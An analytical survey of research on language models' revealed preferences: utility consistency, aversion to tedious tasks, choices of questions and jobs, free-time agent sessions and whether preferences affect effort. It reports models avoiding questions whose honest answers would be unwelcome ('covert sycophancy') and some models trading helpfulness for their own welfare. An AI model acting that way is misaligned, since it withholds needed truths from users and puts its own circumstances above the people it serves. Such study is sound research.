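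Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, they preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged models to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting entries 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had room to improve. The models also wrote somewhat worse when winning would fund something harmful. A model may have ranked the outcomes consistently without treating a make-believe prize as a reason to write better. The result is strong evidence against assuming that fitted utilities generally motivate models, but it doesn't show that they never affect a model's actions.

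Results also depend on how a study handles the order of the options. Some models keep answering "A" even after the outcomes swap places. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 choice, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. To support this interpretation, they report that utilities fit better after averaging, but the fit would also improve if a bias toward the letter A were masking a real preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead requires a rational model to be equally likely to choose each label for the same option. A model that favours one letter would fail that test, though it could do well on one that averages over both orders.

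Ajayi and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so this doesn't explain why their conclusion differs from that of *Utility Engineering*. In the points game, however, the option with the most points was always the number 3. A model that tended to answer "3" would appear to choose based only on points.

A more important difference is that one study tested new pairs from a fixed list of outcomes, while the other tested new versions of the outcomes. Suppose the composer ranks her twelve unfinished problems without contradicting herself, then fixes a flaw in the third, and the improved version drops to sixth. Her original ranking was consistent but a poor guide to how she would judge new versions. Language models could have very few cycles in their preferences among 500 familiar outcomes and still respond erratically when one of those outcomes is improved.

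The studies also measure capability differently. A comparison by MMLU score includes tiny models that may barely understand the questions, and such models will look inconsistent whatever they prefer. GPT-5.4's three sizes are all recent models from the same developer, and switching reasoning on changes how a model uses its abilities without changing its size. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) ranks its 20 models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Consistency may improve quickly as models learn to understand the choices, and then depend more on training and reasoning than on size, but no study here tests this directly.

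Training makes it hard to isolate the effect of ability. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, cite both main studies and expect coherence to increase, partly because developers now train models to behave the same way when a prompt changes in irrelevant ways. If they are right, newer models may become more consistent because of this training, and not because smarter agents naturally make their preferences more coherent. Omohundro predicted that capable machines would repair conflicts in their own preferences, but none of these experiments gave a model the chance to find such a conflict and decide whether to remove it.

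### Consistent preferences for bad or pointless ends

A model's preferences can fit a utility function well and still be appalling. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Making its preferences more consistent could entrench this valuation instead of correcting it.

A machine that wanted only titanium cubes could get a perfect score on the ladders, because a flat win-rate curve passes. On a ladder about recovery from an operation, it would ignore the patient's health unless that affected the number of cubes, so the win rate would be the same from the worst recovery to the best.

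## What AI systems do when they choose their own tasks

Most of the experiments on models' preferences asked about outcomes that would never happen, such as the model getting a kayak. *AI Revealed Preferences* comes closer to the question of how an agent uses its time, because the models had to do the tasks they chose. The researchers offered pairs of tasks to 20 models from 10 developers. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then started work. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which score 57.

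### Short lists and long lists

To test for aversion to tedium, the researchers had models choose between doing a short list of items and doing one twice as long. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, inventing metaphors and making up funny meanings for acronyms. Each model made 900 choices, most of them ranging from 5 items versus 10 to 80 versus 160.

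A model might choose the shorter list because it avoids long answers of any kind. The researchers therefore compared tedious and creative tasks at similar lengths of output. For each kind of task they fitted the curve

P(shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T)

where T is the average number of tokens the model produces for the shorter list, a and b are constants that fit the model's choices, and σ turns any number into a probability. They averaged each curve over the range of lengths the model produced, and subtracted the result for creative tasks from the result for tedious ones. If a model takes the shorter list 80 per cent of the time when the work is tedious and 55 per cent of the time when it is creative, the gap is 0.25.

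The gap was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with the index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that ran without reasoning. The 0.58 correlation isn't statistically significant in such a small group. The more capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones, while the trend in the other group came mainly from the tedious tasks.

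Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a machine wouldn't get bored by default. These models learned from text by people who do get bored, so they aren't a good test of that view. A model could also avoid long lists for other reasons. If it converts each temperature correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will get a list of 80 completely right about 45 per cent of the time, but a list of 160 only 20 per cent. A model that wanted to avoid mistakes would therefore have a good reason to prefer short lists of conversions. That reason wouldn't apply to metaphors, which can't be wrong in the same way. However, more capable models presumably make fewer mistakes, so this explains the aversion better than it explains the trend, unless they are also better at foreseeing their mistakes.

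Part of the trend could come from models that favour whichever option comes first. The researchers randomised the order of the two lists, so a model that always took the first option would choose the shorter list half the time for every kind of task, and its gap would be zero. In the other experiments, this bias was much stronger in models without reasoning. It is therefore less of a problem for the result among reasoning models, which is also the stronger result.

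### Questions and jobs

The researchers also let models choose which of two questions to answer. They took 180 real questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they asked models to write about anything they wanted, then had another model invent a question that might have prompted each piece. For example, an essay about fungi led to a casual question about what makes fungi so special.

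Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category. Concept explanations and troubleshooting came next, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements came near the bottom. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically large enough that it would choose the favourite 97 per cent of the time. The models also ranked the categories similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

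The models' preference for leisure questions is some evidence that their choices carry over from one setting to another, since these questions led back to what the models wrote unprompted. But a model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the rest. The leisure questions also tend to be abstract and open-ended, which makes them hard to get wrong. The models may have been choosing easy or familiar work, which a person might not call leisure.

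In a larger set of 514 questions, models tended to avoid those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. If two questions were otherwise alike, the fitted scores imply that a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14 per cent of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the person without having to flatter them. The models themselves had labelled which answers would be unwelcome, and they often disagreed. The aversion was stronger under each model's own labels than under the majority's.

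To test how models choose between jobs, the researchers used 180 tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work from 44 occupations. Models generally preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and avoided real estate, retail and finance. They agreed less about jobs than about questions, with a median correlation of 0.53. The researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

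### Fewer cycles in real choices

More capable models were also more consistent in choosing questions. The correlation between a model's index score and the logarithm of its rate of intransitive cycles was −0.67. This supports the finding of Mazeika and colleagues with evidence from tasks that models actually had to do. Replacing the index score with each of six other measures, including release date and scores on a science test, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82.

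Some models' tendency to favour an option because of its position explains part of this. When two jobs were otherwise equally attractive, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first one listed were 257 to 1. Because the researchers shuffled the order, a model that always takes the first option produces cycles about as often as one that chooses at random. When they removed the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14. For jobs it fell to −0.25 among 13 models, which is not statistically significant, though a sample that small can't rule out a moderate trend.

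The researchers prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a model incoherent if its choices form cycles, whether or not its habits about position cause them. This is reasonable for judging how far anyone can rely on a model's choices, but the results are less convincing as evidence of conflicting ends. Like the shopper facing identical tins of soup, a weak model may have no preference between writing a sales report and valuing a house.

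Stronger preferences could also reduce cycles without resolving any conflict, because indecision alone can cause a cycle. After adjusting for position, more capable models had stronger preferences among both questions (a correlation of 0.51) and jobs (0.55). Reasoning may also explain the drop in cycles, because the six lowest-scoring models all ran without it and the six highest-scoring models could all use it.

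### Free time

The researchers then gave the models no options to choose from. In one experiment, each model wrote 20 pieces on any subject and in any form. Another model labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 pieces "contemplative". The next most common label, "whimsical", went to 19. Memory was the most popular subject, followed by attention. The models rarely wrote anything instructive, although much of what people ask them to write is instructive.

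The models' activities differed more when they had tools. The researchers told each model that it had some free time and gave it a terminal and web access for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used the tools more (a correlation of 0.65 between the index and the number of tool calls) and covered more topics in a session (0.56).

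This resembles Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, that people enjoy more complex activities as their abilities grow. But some of the weaker models got confused by the tools and gave up early, so they may have done less because they were less able. Covering many topics is also hard to justify as exploration, which is useful when there is time left to use what one finds. These sessions ended after ten turns, and the next one began on a fresh machine. A model could still explore for the sake of exploring, and the prompt didn't tell it how much time it had.

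Longer periods of freedom might reveal more settled projects. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run. At the end of a cycle, the agent's last message became its starting point for the next. It could store notes and write to a human operator, who replied only when the agent wrote first. The agents fell into three groups:

| Activity | Runs | Models |
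|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on themselves | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about their own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one run, o3 read about how ants find routes, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warnings, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the steps in text and found four bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to predict its own behaviour. It forecast that it would begin the next cycle by writing to the operator, but it read its notes instead. It then revised the experiment to predict only the general kind of action. Opus 4.1 began one run with the paradox of a ship whose planks are all replaced, then moved on to chaos theory, and later to the question of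 whether its conversation with a mortal operator was a finite game.

These were all leading models in 2025, so their differences probably come more from training than from ability. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the text the models learned from, and does not claim that the agents were conscious. Szeider also used low randomness settings, which make repeated runs more alike, so the models may look more predictable than they are. Grok 4 still did something different each time, even at the lowest possible setting.

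The tools probably mattered as well. Agents with a terminal drew fractals, while agents with a notebook and someone to write to often wrote about themselves. What the agents wrote about their inner lives is weak evidence about what they enjoyed. Szeider had all six models rate how much experience the agent in each record had, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the ratings for some records ranged from 1 to 9.

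### Developers' own tests

Anthropic reports its models' task preferences in system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. The tasks that models preferred tended to be more helpful, less harmful and different in difficulty from those they avoided. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work with room to explore independently.

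Preferences in later models don't all shift in the same direction. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model expressed a preference for more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Mythos 5 was also somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness ahead of its own circumstances. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model was more willing than older models to give up helpfulness for changes meant to benefit its own welfare. The two models therefore moved in opposite directions on what seems to be a similar trade-off. The comparison is rough, since the wording of the questions may differ, but it gives little support to the idea that ability alone determines what a model prefers.

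Mythos 5 also repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The request seems sensible, whatever caused it. *AI Revealed Preferences* points out that Anthropic's tests cover only one family of models and five features of tasks.

### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

If the chess composer said she loved chess but put no more effort into it than into her tax return, her friends might doubt her. Models can be tested in the same way. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then looked for signs of the ranking in the models' other work.

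The ranking closely predicted the models' advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the order implied by the model's answers correlated with its own ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the recipients low. But advising someone to donate to A is nearly the same judgement as preferring A. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.

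The results for effort were different. Slama and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about short passages and told each model that a correct answer would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient high, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Even the positive effects were tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9 per cent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for its favourites. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking, the researchers found no effect, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

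Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may push them to do well no matter who benefits. Or the rankings may reflect associations the models learned from text, which are strong enough to settle a choice but not to affect how they perform a task. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results are weak evidence of what a model would do with time to plan.

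Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when a high-ranked outcome was at stake. Allowing reasoning in a follow-up test on essays made no difference. Larger gaps between the outcomes didn't produce larger effects, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing over a competition with no outcome attached. Small changes to the instructions had more effect. When the prompt called the model a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one, judges preferred the result 61.2 per cent of the time.

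A model's answers can also be a poor guide to its choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the weight models gave to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, equality and the environment, then used these estimates to predict the last round of several games, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual results, most consistently for the money the model itself received.

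These results make it risky to treat a model's choice of task as evidence of a desire like the composer's love of chess, but they don't show that the choice is meaningless. *AI Revealed Preferences* records which task a model takes on, and an agent that picks its own work could neglect dull jobs without doing the jobs it chooses badly.

### Whether any of these choices are irrational

It is hard to say that a model is wasting its free time without knowing what, if anything, it wants for its own sake. A model that spends a session drawing fractals may have no better use for the time. Its developers might prefer that it sort word lists, but the researchers had set the session aside, and it took no time away from customers.

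The instructions also invited this behaviour. A model whose only final end was to follow its prompt would still draw fractals when prompted to do whatever it liked. Szeider's prompt invited exploration more directly, describing the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and instructing it to choose what to explore. The agents may therefore have pursued their projects to follow instructions rather than because they wanted them for their own sake, and we can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

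*AI Revealed Preferences* calls many of the preferences emergent, because training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, and they have no obvious reason to make models dislike real estate. But the researchers couldn't test base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from the text the models first learned from. People presumably write more fondly about memory than about alphabetical order, and a model could pick up both attitudes. Even if a preference has a known cause, it isn't necessarily irrational, since the composer's love of chess has causes too.

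Avoiding unwelcome truths looks more like a fault. If a model's ends include honesty and helpfulness, it serves them badly by passing over someone who needs to hear bad news. In the experiment, however, the model could answer only one of two questions, and it may have chosen the one where an answer seemed likely to help more. Researchers could test this by varying how much each person stood to gain from an answer.

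Researchers could test the aversion to tedium in a similar way, by first giving the model an aim. Suppose they ask it to convert as many temperatures as possible, and it agrees. If it then chose a list of 40 over a list of 80, even though it expected to get every conversion right, it would have chosen a poor means to that aim. The choice would make sense only if avoiding dull work was another of its ends.
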